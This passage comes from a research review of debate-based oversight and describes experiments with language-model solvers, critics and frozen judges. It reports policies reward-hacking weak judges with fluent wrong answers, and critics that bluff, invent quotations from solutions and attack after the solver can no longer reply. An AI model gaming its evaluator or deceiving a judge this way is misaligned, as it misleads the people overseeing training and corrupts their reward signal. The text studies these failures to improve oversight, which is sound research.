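Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the ordinary judge and a critic alone. The rebuttal had not helped the ordinary judge, whose performance was already holding up.

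The weakened judge started with a lower MCC, but with a rebuttal its MCC declined about as fast as the ordinary judge's did in a debate without a rebuttal. The policy can apparently learn from a mediocre judge, though more slowly, as long as the judge does not keep getting worse.

According to Kenton and colleagues, reward hacking becomes worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Their results with a weakened judge can't show whether this gap in strength is the cause, because weakening a judge both lowers its own quality and widens the gap. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two effects by training two small policies on school mathematics problems against different frozen judges, without a critic. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers. The table shows the results for the smaller policy (0.5 billion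 parameters).

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Wrong answers accepted | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps (33% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1) | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 28% → 76% | 30% |

Better judges were fooled less thoroughly, but size did not reliably predict this across model families, as the two 7-billion-parameter judges show. The gap in ability between judge and policy did not predict how soon the fooling began. In one planned comparison, the judge with the greater advantage over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Wang cautions that 12 combinations of policy and judge are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy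 did. A judge weaker than its policy, the case that worries Kenton and colleagues most, is therefore still largely untested.

The wrong answers that the judge accepted were mostly fluent. In one, every step is right except the last, where the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that this weakness is structural, because a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown does not reliably depend on whether the answer is correct.

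Testing judges before training also does not show which ones will last. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), four judges had similar accuracy on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones generally held up better once a policy was learning to evade them. This matches what Eisenstein and colleagues found for reward models. A developer therefore has to test a frozen judge while optimising a policy against it.

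### The critic can exploit the judge too

Debate rewards the critic, like the solver, for persuading the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour long arguments, and the critic had the advantage of seeing the solution before writing. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will normally end this way unless developers restrict the players. Training stayed stable when they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in separate runs and reduced the reward for any excess.

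The limited critic was still not honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections were good. In one algebra problem, it pointed out that the solver's minimum was impossible because the equation had only one real root at that value, not the three required. At other times it quibbled over the problem's wording. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and writing its accusations in capital letters.

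Another team saw the same behaviour in a similar experiment with openly available models and a smaller judge. Its critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solver, then attacked the solution in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising and ended higher than it did without a critic. Kenton and colleagues point out that the policy had nearly mastered these easier problems at the start, which led the other team to handicap it by limiting the length of its reasoning. The published curves also come from a single random seed.

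The solver can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and an aggressive critic reduces these figures to 30% and 10%. A right solution is still three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions, but the difference has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 20. If the critic won every time, the difference would be zero, and the reward would carry no information about which solutions are right. This would explain why some bluffing by the critic does little harm, while a critic that always wins ruins training.

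The solver's exploits do more damage than the critic's, because they lead the judge to reward wrong solutions rather than withhold reward from right ones. In discussing their results, Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that argues like a defence lawyer, regardless of the truth, provided the solver's first answer improves. This is a more modest aim than the hope expressed in the 2018 proposal that both sides would learn to be honest. The word limit that restrains bluffing also leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

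In some runs, the team also told the solver to give a convincing wrong answer, but training overrode the instruction. Accuracy started much lower but eventually reached a similar peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes. When the critic was also told to mislead a weakened judge, the judge did worse but the solver's accuracy held up. An instruction in a prompt is a mild test, though, since a deceptive habit that a model has already learned may be much harder to train away.

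### Does the critic have to learn?

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, approximated debate training in 2026 without training any models. For each question, its researchers sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and in some tests 20 rebuttals to each critique. A judge scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver submitted the best of n solutions and the critic replied with the best of m critiques, varying n and m separately. With rebuttals, each question takes about 52,500 model outputs and costs around $500.

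The experiment used 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. On the programming questions, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly led to less accurate solutions. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but choosing the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made no measurable difference on any question type. Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

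To test whether debate helps only because it uses more text, the researchers gave the solver as much extra thinking as the longest debates used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but worse on the proofs.

In contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic was no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. Both results may be right. Best-of-n sampling can choose only among solutions that the original model already writes, and an ordinary critic can deal with those. Reinforcement learning can make a once-rare habit, such as inventing endorsements, appear in nearly every solution, and a critic that never changes may have no good reply to it. This explanation would fit Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update the critic several times for each update to its opponent.

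Both results are also weak. Arcadia Alignment's estimates became noisier as it optimised the critic harder, so it could have missed a small benefit. Kenton and colleagues used separate models as their frozen critics and give few details of those runs. Training one solver against a frozen copy of the starting model and another against a copy that keeps learning would test the point directly.

### What the judge does with a criticism

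Elasky and colleagues studied the judge's side of the debate, again without training. Stronger models wrote solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles, and weaker models judged whether each solution was correct. A critic could agree or disagree with the solution. In the comparison, the solver argued for its solution without a critic. They measured the judge by macro-F1, which averages the scores for recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. In the earlier example of a judge that comes to accept almost everything, macro-F1 would fall from 0.81 to 0.50.

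The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
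| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first figure fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. Neither of the last two gains is distinguishable from zero.

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated a criticism as a claim to check. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. The debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in every pair, so that advantage alone does not predict whether debate will help. We can't tell from this study which of the other two conditions matters more, because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed together.

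Where debate helped, it did so mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting wrong solutions is the kind of error that a policy exploits in training. The judge's rate of rejecting correct solutions hardly changed. On the programming problems, a second solver arguing for its own solution did not produce the same gain, so the critic contributed more than extra computation. Rebuttals added nothing, which is consistent with Kenton and colleagues' result for their ordinary judge, but not with their finding that rebuttals helped a weakened judge during training.

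In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's assessments, which is sensible when the critic's arguments match those assessments. Training a critic to win can reward arguments that don't match them. A developer could therefore measure both conditions before training, as Elasky and colleagues recommend, and would need to measure them again as the critic changed.

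In each pair, the critic and the judge also came from the same developer. A commenter on the researchers' later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, pointed out that such a critic may miss the same errors as the judge. A critic from another model family might find different errors.

### A few checks can be worse than none

If a judge is vulnerable to bluffing, an obvious remedy is to let it check some facts. One researcher tested this in 2026 with debates about three invented worlds. The debaters, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, had a page-long description of the world they were debating. One argued for the correct answer to a question about it and the other for a wrong one. The judge couldn't see the description, but could ask another model whether it supported a particular statement. That model could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge's query budget was the number of questions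 it could ask.

| Questions allowed | Debates | Dishonest wins, 70-billion-parameter judge | Dishonest wins, 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 318 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 318 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 318 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 318 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 39 | 0% | Not tested |

The larger judge was wrong roughly five times as often with two questions as with none. The zero in the last row comes from only 39 debates. If the true rate were still 1.9%, 39 debates would have a 47% chance of producing no dishonest wins, so the result does not show that 20 questions are better than none.

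The researcher read the debates that the judge got wrong when it could ask questions but had got right when it couldn't. The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from asking about something true and getting a misleading reply. In one debate, it asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and did not mention any dispute, but the reply was no, which made the honest debater look unreliable. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and then trusted the rest of that debater's case.

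Part of this is a fault in the experiment, since the answering model should have replied "not addressed". But people are also impressed by facts that are true but irrelevant. In the circuit game, the critic tells the judge where to look, and the rules determine what the answer proves. The judge in these debates had to choose what to check and decide how much each reply mattered. With only one or two replies, it had little other evidence to weigh against a misleading one. Nobody trained these debaters, and a debater that learned to plant impressive, irrelevant facts could make the problem worse.

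### Updating the critic or updating the judge

Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than updating the reward model to keep working as models become more capable, because debate uses the policy's own abilities to help the judge. The critic improves when the policy does. They suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it.

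The judge in the experiment was never updated, but the evaluation as a whole still changed because the critic kept learning throughout training. The critic did this without any new labels. This is an advantage over retraining in rounds, which usually needs new, trustworthy labels each time.

However, the critic can affect the verdict only through the frozen judge. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used known answers to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, possibly because the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too noisy. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a developer with trustworthy labels might do better to train a new judge than to train a critic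 for the old one.

Some methods update the judge without collecting new labels each time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes one in which the reward model competes with the policy and repeatedly adapts to its latest outputs. The paper warns that the reward model and policy may settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see. The same could happen in a debate if a solver and a critic both learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

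None of these experiments compares debate with judge updating using equal resources. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with the same frozen judge alone. Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of updating a reward model but had no critic. Elasky and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment trained neither the debaters nor the judge. The claim that debate scales better is therefore a reasonable prediction that hasn't been tested directly.

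An equal comparison would have to account for both computation and labels. Debate used only about half of each batch to train the solver, at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and took more steps to reach its peak. The judge also had more to read. A fair test would let the rival method use the same amount of computation by retraining its judge, and would count every label it used. It could start from one policy and one set of problems, and compare a judge with a learning critic, a judge retrained in rounds, and a judge with both. Mathematics would be a convenient first subject because reference answers could supply both the labels and the final measurement. The researchers could then add errors to the labels to find out how unreliable human judgement would have to be before adding a critic improved results more than retraining the judge, given the same computation and labels.
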